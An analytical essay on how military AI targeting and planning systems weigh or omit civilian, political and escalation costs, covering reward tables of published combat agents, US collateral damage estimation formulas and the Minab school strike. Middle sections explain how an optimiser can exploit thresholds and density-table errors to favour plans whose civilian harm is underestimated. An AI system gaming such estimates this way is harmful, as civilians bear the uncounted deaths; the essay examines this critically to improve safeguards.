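# Representing Civilian, Political and Escalation Costs in the Objectives and Constraints of Military AI

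## How a military AI system is told what to seek and what to avoid

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find targets, match weapons to them, draft plans of attack and fly drones. Such a system ranks possible actions and proposes or takes the highest-ranked one. Its builders determine the ranking by defining success as an objective, a quantity for the system to maximize. Sometimes they also set constraints, which specify what the system must avoid. A harm that is in neither the objective nor the constraints does not affect the choice, however grave it is.

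Four harms are easy to leave out when specifying what a military AI system should avoid. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), published in Newsweek, describes examples of three from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The first is civilian casualties. On the opening day an American strike hit a girls' elementary school in the town of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children (other tolls differ). The second is escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. The third is danger to the government waging the war, which can range from a lost election to a coup. President Trump and Vice President Vance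 have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's defeats in the midterm elections of 3 November. The fourth is strain on alliances. In a hypothetical case, an ally lends an airfield, then closes it after a strike launched from there kills some of the ally's own citizens in a foreign port.

### Three kinds of system

An optimiser searches a set of possible plans for the one that scores highest. The standard military example is weapon-target assignment, the problem of deciding which weapons to fire at which targets. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) gives the usual formula:

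$$\max_{x}\ \sum_{i} a_i\Bigl(1-\prod_{j}(1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}\Bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i} x_{ij}\le D_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the value of target $i$, $p_{ij}$ the chance that one weapon of type $j$ hits it, $x_{ij}$ the number of such weapons fired at it, and $D_j$ the stock of that type. The product is the chance that every shot misses, so the bracket is the chance of at least one hit and the sum is the expected damage. Two missiles with a 70 per cent chance each give 1 − 0.3², or a 91 per cent chance of at least one hit. The formula accounts for targets, weapons and stocks, but not for people living near the targets. A variant in *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) seeks to minimise both surviving targets and weapons used. Such problems typically need an answer within seconds, which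 leaves little time for anyone to add a missing consideration by hand.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error in a simulated environment. It receives a numerical reward as it acts and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total, without being told which tactics to use. Asher, Basak and colleagues (2022), reviewing the method for the US Army Research Laboratory, noted that the reward function ultimately determines which action is best for the agent in a given situation. They also warned that an agent that simply acts optimally could cause catastrophic losses if the mission had changed unexpectedly.

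People instruct a language-model agent in prose. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a fixed prompt telling it to act as a commander's assistant, along with excerpts of Army doctrine on attack and defence. They then supplied the mission, the terrain and a list of the units on both sides. Within seconds the model returned several candidate plans, which the military calls courses of action. A user picked one, asked for changes in plain English and approved the final version. Other researchers have language models play governments. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), each model receives profiles of all the nations and a log of recent moves before every turn, and returns its reasoning with a list of actions.

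Some designs combine objectives with constraints. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a planning framework from Zhengzhou University in China, uses language-model agents to propose routes and coordinate bombers with fighters. The planning agent must maximise a utility function within limits on resources, timing and the logic of the actions, and a rule-based checker sends faulty plans back for repair.

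### Where a cost can enter

Suppose one missile with a 70 per cent chance of hitting can be fired at either of two targets. A fuel depot in open desert is worth 10 points, so the expected damage is 7. A command post under an occupied apartment block is worth 10.1 points, so the expected damage is 7.07. The weapon-target formula selects the command post, whether 4 or 400 people live above it.

Suppose the staff expect a strike on the post to kill 40 residents. Armed forces make such estimates through a procedure called collateral damage estimation. The builders can include those deaths in the objective as a penalty, an amount subtracted for each unit of harm. At 0.01 points per expected death, the post's score drops to 6.67, below the depot's. But if the builders raise the post's worth to 20, it scores 13.6 even after the penalty, and the system strikes it. A constraint that limits expected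 deaths to ten rules out the post whatever its worth. A prohibition removes the apartment block from the list of targets and needs no estimate of deaths.

Prohibitions also address a weakness of objectives that depend only on results. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies reward functions in which an outcome's value does not depend on how the agent brought it about. A rule against an act, such as firing on a hospital, is awkward to write into such a function, but a list of permitted actions can simply leave the act out.

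The simplest way to make a language model account for a cost is to write it into the instructions, such as "avoid strikes near homes". How far the model complies then has to be tested. Huang and colleagues added their checker because language models still make errors under strict numerical limits, and a vaguer instruction about homes is harder to check.

Human approval is the last place to account for civilian, political and escalation costs. A reviewer can reject a plan for a reason the system was not given, if they know of that reason and have time to consider it.

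### Why a missing cost counts as zero

The full value of a plan can be written as expected damage minus λ times expected deaths, where λ is the penalty per death. If the second term is left out, the search returns the same plan as it would with λ set to 0. Leaving a harm out of the objective therefore gives it a weight of zero, and in the example above, a gain of 0.07 points is then enough to justify any number of deaths.

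An AI system's objective can differ from what its designers want even if they don't intend it to. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* treats this gap as normal, since what designers want is too complex to codify exactly and the agent therefore optimises a proxy, an approximation to it.

This conclusion has three qualifications. First, an omitted harm sometimes occurs alongside one that the objective counts, so a penalty for using ammunition also reduces the number of bombs that fall near houses. But the penalty is the same for a bomb dropped in the desert, and it does not distinguish the depot from the apartment block. Second, a human reviewer can supply the missing weight under the conditions just given. Third, an agent used only in simulation harms nobody, so the omission starts to matter when someone uses the trained behaviour, or the same reward, in real operations.

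Language models are a partial exception because they acquire dispositions from their training text. If an instruction omits civilians, the weight the model gives them is unknown, and no one in the chain of command has chosen it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* notes the difficulty of making models unlearn entrenched biases and harmful associations, and suggests that such risks would plausibly persist in models retrained for military use. It seems to me right to assume by default that they persist in any planner built on a commercial model.

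### What published combat agents count

The clearest recent example comes from the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes a prototype that would let the leader of a small unit simulate a plan, or ask for a better one, within the few hours available before a mission. Its reinforcement-learning agents practise one task, "attack to destroy", and these are all the rewards that the environment gives them:

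| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Whole enemy unit killed (success) | +5 |
| Whole friendly squad killed (failure) | −5 |
| One enemy killed | +0.45 |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Decision that brings the agent closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| Time runs out (5,000 steps) | 0 |

The table sets the penalty for losing a soldier slightly higher than the reward for killing an enemy. It includes no reward or penalty involving civilians, damaged homes, allies or a widening of the fight.

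A penalty for harming civilians would teach the agents nothing unless the simulation also contained civilians they could harm. The agents train in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California, and Corbett puts two squads of about ten soldiers each into it and no villagers. Each agent observes only its own coordinates and those of its objective, so to avoid civilians who move about, it would also have to observe them.

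The early results show how closely an agent's behaviour can follow reward values that are slightly wrong. After nearly four hours of training the rewards had converged, yet the squad never destroyed the enemy. The baseline run averaged a reward of 7.75 with no kills and no losses. Corbett attributes this to early convergence on a local optimum, a course of action better than similar ones but not the best available. The reward values suggest why the agent might settle on such a course. If it makes a decision at every step, 5,000 decisions that each close the distance earn 10 points, twice the bonus for wiping out the enemy unit. The best-scoring variant, at 8.66, also had no kills. The only variant with any kills scored 2.04, but Corbett had switched off the rewards for individual kills and losses in that variant, so the totals are not strictly comparable. All these results concern outcomes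 that the designer did include in the rewards. Corbett proposes, but has not yet tested, methods that start from the leader's own plan. If the leader routed the squad around a school, the agent would then learn some of that caution without anyone having to assign it a reward value.

Other recent agents use much the same measures. Huang and colleagues rank plans by the rate of mission success, minus a weighted sum of friendly losses and ammunition spent, minus a penalty for straying from the planned path. The score does not measure what either side's bombs hit besides the opposing force. Their system had an overall success rate of 61 per cent, against 49 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro planning alone. The drone agent in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) is rewarded for reaching its destination and penalized for entering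 enemy detection range, leaving the permitted area or failing the mission.

Earlier systems also left civilians out of their scoring. In 2024 Goecks and Waytowich scored their language model's plans in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit neutralised, and lost 10 for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly unit lost. The doctrine excerpts they list cover forms of manoeuvre, attack and defence, and the mission text included the order to "destroy all hostile forces". *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, trained agents in a simple combat simulator called Atlatl. Agents gained a point for each point of damage they inflicted and lost one for each they suffered. The score also counted cities as ground to hold, worth 24 points per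 phase of play divided by the number of cities on the map. According to *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024), holding urban areas stood in for all operations to seize and hold ground. Black added that users could readily adjust the scoring, so the scoring code did not prevent the inclusion of civilians.

A civil example shows that a simple formula can include casualties in an AI system's objective. The agent in *Brittle by Design?* (2026) coordinates the fight against a simulated wildfire. Its measure of effectiveness starts at 1 and subtracts a quarter of each of four fractions: burnt area, the cost of that area, emissions and casualties, each divided by the worst that the region could suffer. It subtracts a further 1 if the fire escapes the region. The worst case for casualties is the death of everyone who lives there, so in a region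 of 10,000 people, 100 deaths count the same as losing 1 per cent of the largest area that could burn. Many people would reject that weighting, and they can do so because the formula makes it explicit.

These are research prototypes, and they may not resemble what armies field. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), who work in the South Korean defence establishment and at a university, say in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that secrecy makes it hard to assess how mature military planning systems are. A classified system could contain a civilian term that no published one has. But Larry Lewis, a former adviser on civilian harm to the US State and Defense Departments, told O'Connor that armed forces seldom request features to prevent civilian harm when they order AI tools, and therefore do not receive any.

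### The legal minimum

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, sets minimum requirements for all such systems. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require attackers to verify the target, choose means and timing that spare civilians as far as feasible, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Distinction is the easiest of the three to write as a prohibition. Proportionality compares two unlike quantities, and experts dispute whether a machine could ever judge what is excessive. Precautions govern how people prepare an attack, so a reward term for the attack's result cannot capture them.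 None of the three rules limits strain on allies, risk to the attacker's own government or escalation, so a system could satisfy all of them and still give those harms no weight.

### Targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States used AI in targeting against Iran on an unprecedented scale. Its main tool, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, drone feeds and intelligence reports to propose targets. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. He adds that in March the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding. Lyngaas reported for CNN, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that Anthropic's model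 Claude also sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders.

The objectives of these systems are known only secondhand. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries deploy them "primarily to maximize operational efficiency" by generating as many potential high-value targets as possible. He said the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory.

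Officials say that people supply the judgement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", and a Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. Lyngaas found that the law makes commanders responsible for minimising civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever the technology, and otherwise sets no explicit limit on where in the process AI may be used.

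On this account, weighing the omitted costs is left almost entirely to the people who approve targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel, so no single officer faced that pace, but Feldstein describes the time for reviewing each target as "exceedingly small".

A reviewer may lack accurate information as well as time, as the Minab school strike shows. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which relies on Bloomberg's account of an internal Pentagon inquiry, an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. A penalty on civilian deaths would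 probably have changed little, since any estimate of those deaths would have relied on the same wrong record.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, drawing on the same Bloomberg report, adds that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to check targets. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, and the available reports do not show that any AI system chose the school by itself. After the strike became public, Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would rule it out.

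## Estimating civilian harm before an attack

To put civilian casualties into an objective or a constraint, a designer needs a numerical estimate of them for each possible attack. The US armed forces produce one through collateral damage estimation, and the last step of the procedure fits on a one-page worksheet. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the method in detail. The Pentagon initially restricted this instruction to military and government networks but has since released it.

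The 2015 text is no longer in force. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026), the plan for the five-day course that qualifies American analysts, cites a version dated 31 July 2024. The version letter has changed from B to E, which suggests three revisions since 2015. The outline of the method has stayed the same. The course covers the same five levels of analysis, and students still look up radii in tables and fill in a casualty worksheet. The syllabus contains no thresholds or formula, so the values below are from 2015 and the current ones may differ. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands and a NATO centre in Britain teach the same course, so allied forces share much of the method, including its gaps.

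The documented changes up to 2015 are modest. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) merged a 2007 manual on estimating casualties with a separate policy on protected sites. The 2015 edition dropped a check on the target's size from level 2 and added a way to count people in large buildings with both military and civilian uses.

### Five questions and a hazard area

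Before an attack, the staff must answer five questions, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff put roughly as follows:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or environmental hazards within the weapon's reach?
3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian and non-combatant casualties will the attack probably cause?
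5. Is that harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

A program could take over some of these questions more easily than others. The third requires a search through weapons and methods, which suits an optimiser, and the fourth requires a calculation. The fifth contains the legal test of proportionality. The first is a yes-or-no question, and the analyst gets the answer from somebody else. The 2015 edition reworded it because identifying the target is not primarily the analyst's job, though the analyst must confirm that somebody has identified it and stop if nobody has.

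Analysts use a collateral effects radius, which is the distance from the point of impact beyond which the risk to people or buildings falls below a set threshold. It combines the reach of the warhead's effects with two errors, which are how far the weapon may land from its aim point and how far the target's true position may be from the recorded one. Each error is the radius of a circle that should contain the true point 90 per cent of the time. The total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 3 and 4 units give a total of 5. The technical staff who compile the tables round the radii up so that the estimates lean towards caution.

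The analyst draws the radius around the target's outline, or around the aim point, to get the collateral hazard area. If the area contains no civilian or protected object, the analyst rates the attack "low" and stops, and the method supports an attack under the assumed conditions. If it does contain one, the rating is "high" and the analyst moves up a level. Each level makes more specific assumptions about the weapon and its use, to try to shrink the hazard area until it contains no such object.

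| Level | What the analyst assumes | Threshold behind the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Under 10 per cent probability of serious wounds to a person standing in the open |
| 2. General analysis | Some precision-guided weapon | As for level 1 |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | A particular weapon and method of use | As for level 1 |
| 4. Refined analysis | A particular weapon and the type of building nearby, with the people indoors | Under 1 per cent fractional structural damage to the building from blast |
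| 5. Casualty analysis | The weapon chosen at an earlier level | None: the analyst estimates the number of casualties |

The thresholds for the first three levels are based on a standard victim in a summer-weight uniform, standing unprotected on open, rolling ground. At level 4, the analyst instead tries to protect the building, assuming that people indoors are harmed mainly by collapse and debris. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that nobody had characterised the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although forces had observed that it was a significant hazard.

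They also word the level 4 threshold in two ways. One passage gives it as less than 1 per cent fractional structural damage, and another as less than a 1 per cent probability of fractional structural damage. A blast that is certain to damage half a per cent of a building meets the first version but fails the second. A trained analyst who reads the radius from a table doesn't need to know which version the table uses, but a programmer who wants to compute the threshold directly does.

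An attack rated as low can still hurt people. Suppose 30 people stand in the open just outside a level 3 hazard area. Each could face an almost 10 per cent chance of serious injury, so nearly three of them could be badly wounded on average, and the attack would still rate as low. The real figure is probably smaller because the radii are rounded up. Attacks that rate as low at levels 1 to 4 never receive a casualty estimate. If a designer enters zero for the missing estimates, the optimiser will treat these attacks as harmless.

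### The casualty formula

Level 5 is the only level at which analysts count people. They go there when the first four levels fail to produce a low rating. They must also go there when the target is dual-use, meaning that it serves civilians as well as the military, when involuntary human shields are present, or when the attack could release a toxic or environmental hazard that the staff cannot prevent. For each building or open space in the hazard area, the analyst calculates:

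$$\text{casualties}=\frac{\text{floor area}\times\text{fraction affected}}{1{,}000}\times\text{people per 1,000 sq ft}\times\text{casualty factor}$$

The floor area is length times width times the number of floors, in square feet. The analyst judges the fraction affected to the nearest 5 per cent. The number of people comes from a table that each regional command maintains, with entries for places such as homes, schools, hospitals and shops by day, by night and during special events such as religious holidays. These entries reflect the maximum normal density for each activity. If observers know how people use a particular building, the analyst can use their figure instead.

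The casualty factor is the share of those people whom the analyst counts as casualties. It is 1.0 for people who are outdoors, in a dual-use target, or in a building that reaches into the inner half of the radius. It is 0.25 for people in a building that touches only the outer half.

In a hypothetical example, a radar site has a block of flats beside it. The block is 100 feet long and 50 feet wide, with four floors, so its total floor area is 20,000 square feet. A quarter of that, 5,000 square feet, lies in the hazard area. At 4 people per 1,000 square feet, that part holds 20 people. The block lies only within the outer half of the radius, so the factor is 0.25 and the estimate is 5 casualties. If one corner reached into the inner half and everything else stayed the same, the factor would be 1.0 and the estimate would be 20.

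The analyst adds up the figures for all the buildings, any human shields, and any casualties that specialist agencies predict from chemical releases or floods, then rounds up to a whole number. In the 2015 method, the commander then compares the total with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value in the rules of engagement. This comparison can restrict the timing of an attack. If the flats held only 1 person per 1,000 square feet by day, the daytime estimate would be 1.25, which rounds up to 2. With a cut-off value of 3, the commander could attack by day but would need higher approval to attack at night.

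The result is a single casualty figure that combines the dead and the wounded. A designer who wants a penalty per death, like the one in the depot and command post example, must also assume how many of the casualties die. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also insist that staff never present the estimate as a precise "casualty count".

### What an optimiser does with a rough estimate

The estimates of 5 and 20 casualties at the radar site differ only because of one threshold, a line halfway along the radius where the estimated danger to a resident quadruples. In reality, somebody just inside the line is about as exposed as somebody just outside it. Yet a constraint of ten expected casualties allows the attack under the first estimate and forbids it under the second.

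A human analyst tries only a handful of options, so the threshold rarely makes much difference. An optimiser may compare thousands of combinations of target, weapon and timing, and its objective favours plans that put a building just on the side of the threshold with the lower casualty estimate. The estimate then drops by 15 casualties while the people in the flats are hardly any safer.

Random errors produce a similar effect. Suppose the correct figure for every plan is 12.5 casualties, and the rough method returns 5 half the time and 20 half the time. Someone who estimates a single plan gets the right answer on average. A program that takes the lowest of ten such estimates gets a 5 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, so its estimate for the chosen plan is almost always 40% of the correct figure. The effect is weaker in practice because real errors are less independent. Several plans for the same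 street, for example, share the same density table. Still, a method that is accurate enough for checking a plan can be badly biased when a program uses it to choose one.

Errors in the density table can also skew a search for low estimates. The table's entry for flats is the same whether the block is half empty or full of families who have fled from elsewhere. If the flats beside the radar held 12 people per 1,000 square feet instead of 4, the estimate at the lower factor should be 15, but the estimate based on the table would still be 5. The search will tend to favour places where the table understates the population, which in wartime include places where displaced people gather.

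Analysts also make choices that change the estimate. When the buildings near a target differ in strength, an analyst may work from the nearest one, the weakest one or each separately, and working from the weakest can produce a higher estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require analysts to be consistent and to record their assumptions for the commander. A designer should settle such choices before the program starts its search, because otherwise it can pick whichever ones favour the plan it already scores highly.

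The designer can reduce these effects by replacing the step between 0.25 and 1.0 with a smooth curve, or by calculating the estimate with both factors whenever a building lies near the line and using the higher result. The designer can also re-estimate the plan the optimiser selects, using a second method that the optimiser has never searched against. All of these have drawbacks. For example, if the system always assumes 20 casualties at the radar site, a limit of ten rules out the attack even though 5 may be the better estimate. The commander may then turn to an alternative whose civilian harm nobody has estimated, such as a ground assault through the same neighbourhood. It seems more honest to give the optimiser a range, here 5 to 20, and show that range to the person who approves the plan, since a single figure implies more precision than the method has.

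It also fits the purpose of the procedure better. *Estimation des dommages collatéraux* (2014), published by the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE), describes the method as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". Having a program enforce the estimate as a limit may be a good idea, but it places more weight on the number than its users intended.

### Harms that the estimate leaves out

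According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the method leaves out passers-by and passing cars unless staff can predict their presence with reasonable certainty, as at a football match or in rush-hour traffic. It assumes that weapons work as designed and crews deliver them as planned. It also ignores secondary explosions, such as those from stored ammunition or fuel, because nobody can predict them consistently. The underlying data assume rolling terrain and soft soil, and on flat, open ground the effects can reach considerably farther than the tables indicate.

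The formula itself excludes other harms. Apart from the chemical, radiological and flood hazards that specialist agencies assess, it counts only people who are in the affected space at the time of the strike. It leaves out a patient who dies a week later because the strike cut a hospital's power, and a resident of a building that the analyst considers shielded by another structure.

These omissions lower the estimate, while the maximum densities and the rounding raise it, and the net effect varies from target to target. A human planner can allow for this, but an optimiser will favour targets whose harm is underestimated. Suppose it can strike either the radar beside the flats or a fuel truck on a road where cars pass at irregular times. The method estimates 5 casualties for the radar and 0 for the truck, because it counts neither the unpredictable cars nor the burning fuel. An optimiser with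 a penalty on casualties will therefore prefer the truck, perhaps wrongly. Even a crude allowance for traffic and fuel would make the comparison fairer.

The 2015 instruction does not require an estimate for direct-fire weapons such as tank guns and aircraft cannon, because it attributes the risk to where the rounds land and not to the explosion. The legal duties still apply to these weapons, so an AI system that directs them needs another source for its civilian-harm term. When time is short, pilots or forward observers may make a "field" estimate, usually a spoken judgement, which the Joint Chiefs call a degraded mode that creates more risk.

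The method also sends a target up to a separate review for sensitive cases if an attack could spread toxic material, or if the staff cannot keep its effects from crossing a border. This can happen even when the casualty estimate is low. For toxic material, one stated reason is the risk of expanding the conflict. An optimiser applies no extra penalty to such a target unless the designer adds one. The designer must at least make the program stop and refer the case to the people who would have reviewed it.

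The largest gap concerns the first of the five questions, whether the target has been correctly identified. The Joint Chiefs of Staff remark in a footnote that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets, citing operational feedback but giving no figures. The method allows for error in the target's position, using the radius that contains the target 90 per cent of the time, but it assumes that a yes to the first question is always correct.

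### The Minab school strike

The strike on the girls' school in Minab is the clearest recent case of such an error. The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They say that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Two Tomahawk missiles had hit the two-storey building and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

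Commercial satellite images, which do not depend on those officials, show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The officials say that staff entered the site, still wrongly classified, into Maven with other potential targets, and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took several minutes.

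The officials also say that nobody from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site. Secretary Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command, which ran the attack, had shrunk from ten people to one. Such a review, which includes mapping the civilian surroundings and estimating who is present, was not mandatory but had become routine. Even the people who investigated the strike are unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

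The American government has published none of this. In March, Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, that investigators thought the United States was probably responsible but had not reached a final conclusion. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that a separate review of the intelligence had been delayed. In July, President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. By October, the formal investigation had been nearly complete for several months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after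 the elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on.

In September the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran went further than the officials, finding reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment.

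Other claims are uncertain or disputed. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported Iranian claims of 168 to 180 dead and quoted the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand, who said that only sources close to the regime had confirmed any number. Zand also said that the school served the children of Revolutionary Guard sailors and that its location used civilians as shields. Even if that were true, the 2015 method would count the children, because it requires analysts to include involuntary and unwitting human shields in the casualty estimate unless the attack can avoid harming them. Accounts of the timing also differ. A caption in the same report puts two strikes about 40 minutes apart, while a munitions specialist told Stewart and Ali that the school and the compound appeared to have been hit at almost the same time.

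The role of AI is the hardest point to settle. The officials blame overreliance on Maven, among other causes, but neither their account nor Palantir's denial shows what the software would have done with a correct record. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that military staff often come to rely on such tools in ways the contracts do not describe.

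The casualty formula counts civilians near the target, but it counts people inside the target only if the analyst has marked it as dual-use. With the school recorded as a military facility, the estimate would have included none of the children inside. A penalty on expected casualties, however large, would therefore have added nothing for them, and their deaths would not have counted towards any casualty limit. A no-strike list that relied on the same record would have failed in the same way. The attack would even have raised the optimiser's score, because the record gave the building military value.

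The 2015 method treats everyone in a dual-use target as a civilian unless intelligence shows otherwise. Designers could change what the term counts by extending that rule to every building. The school would then have had a high estimate, but so would every real barracks and headquarters, and commanders would soon learn to override the estimates.

A more selective approach is to estimate the chance that the record is wrong and multiply it by the harm that would follow. Suppose a mistaken record typically leads to a strike on a building containing 100 civilians. For a target that analysts verified last week, the chance of a mistake might be 1 in 1,000, which adds 0.1 expected casualties. For a record that nobody has reviewed in ten years, it might be 1 in 20, which adds 5 expected casualties, as many as the flats beside the radar add. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard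 to obtain because the staff who believe a record are poorly placed to judge how likely it is to be wrong. But a program can read the age of a record and the date of the latest image.

Older versions of the American procedure contain a rule of this kind. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff required commands to use imagery no more than 90 days old, or up to 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. Under the 2015 edition, an analyst without imagery from the last 90 days had to present the additional risk to the commander. A recent image helps only if someone compares it with the label in the database. At Minab the walls and the painted playground had been visible for years, but the label had not changed.

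After the strike, Palantir built rechecking tools into Maven to attempt that comparison. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the tools had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or how serious they were. This factual check belongs before the harm estimate, because a system can estimate harm accurately but for the wrong building.

### Comparing estimates with recorded casualties

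How far an AI system should trust the estimates depends on how well they have matched actual outcomes. The Pentagon maintains that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes, Defense Daily reported. The 2015 edition includes lessons from operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya and against the Islamic State. This is evidence that the method is updated, but it does not provide the error rate a designer would need to set a margin of safety.

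Measuring the accuracy of civilian harm estimates requires the estimate and the outcome for the same attack. The outcomes are partly public. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, reports to Congress each year on the civilian casualties its operations caused. Its latest report covers 2025 and updates the figures for earlier years (Department of War, 2026). The legal requirement quoted in the report covers casualties caused and does not mention the estimates made beforehand. Analysts record those estimates in target files, so an outside researcher who has only the casualty reports has no estimates to compare with the outcomes.

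Anyone who obtains both the estimates and the actual casualty counts should separate attacks on misidentified targets from the rest. Suppose commanders approve 100 attacks with an estimate of 5 casualties each, or 500 in total. In 99 of them the target is correctly identified, and together they cause 450 casualties. The other attack hits a school misidentified as a military target and causes 150. The method overestimated the harm by a tenth for the 99 attacks but underestimated it by a sixth for all 100. Adjusting the casualty factors would make the estimates for correctly identified targets more accurate, but it would not address the misidentification.

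Commanders tend to approve attacks with low estimates, so the approved attacks will include more than their share of estimates that were too low by chance. Even a method that is unbiased across all planned attacks will therefore seem to underestimate harm in those that went ahead, and an optimiser that selects for low estimates makes this worse. Attacks rated low at the first four levels have no numerical estimate to compare with the outcome, but the sample used to check the method should still include them, because any casualties they cause will have been unpredicted.

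Casualty records also contain errors. A count of zero can mean that nobody was hurt or that nobody investigated. By mid-October, about seven and a half months after the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon had still not released its report, and the available figures ranged from about 150 to 180 dead. A comparison using only official American records would have had to omit the deadliest targeting error of the war or record its deaths as zero. The annual report covering 2026 will show whether the department includes the strike, and with how many deaths.

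## Deciding how much expected civilian harm is acceptable

Once the staff have a casualty estimate, somebody must decide whether it is too high. For more than a decade, American forces used a number called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV) to determine who could approve an attack. If the estimate was no higher than the NCV, the commander in charge of the strike could decide. If it was higher, the commander had to ask somebody more senior, who according to Defense Daily could be the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defence secretary or the president.

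If the NCV is 10, a commander considering an attack with an estimate of 9 must therefore still judge whether the harm is excessive and whether a less harmful method would work. A senior officer may still approve an attack with an estimate of 11.

Writing this rule into an optimiser as the constraint "no more than 10 expected casualties" makes it stricter above 10 and can make it looser below. The optimiser discards an attack with an estimate of 11, so no senior officer ever considers it. If the objective also has no penalty for casualties, an attack with an estimate of 9 scores the same as it would with an estimate of 0. The program would follow the rule more faithfully if it labelled each plan with the rank of the person who must approve it and left the decision to that person.

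### How the threshold came to be read as an allowance

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, gave Defense Daily an account of where the number came from. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, he ran the cell that operated Predator drones. A Predator found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, walking to his car with four other people. Gersten says the team knew the four were bodyguards, but a lawyer at Central Command's headquarters in Florida objected that nobody could prove it. The general in charge held fire, and Omar escaped.

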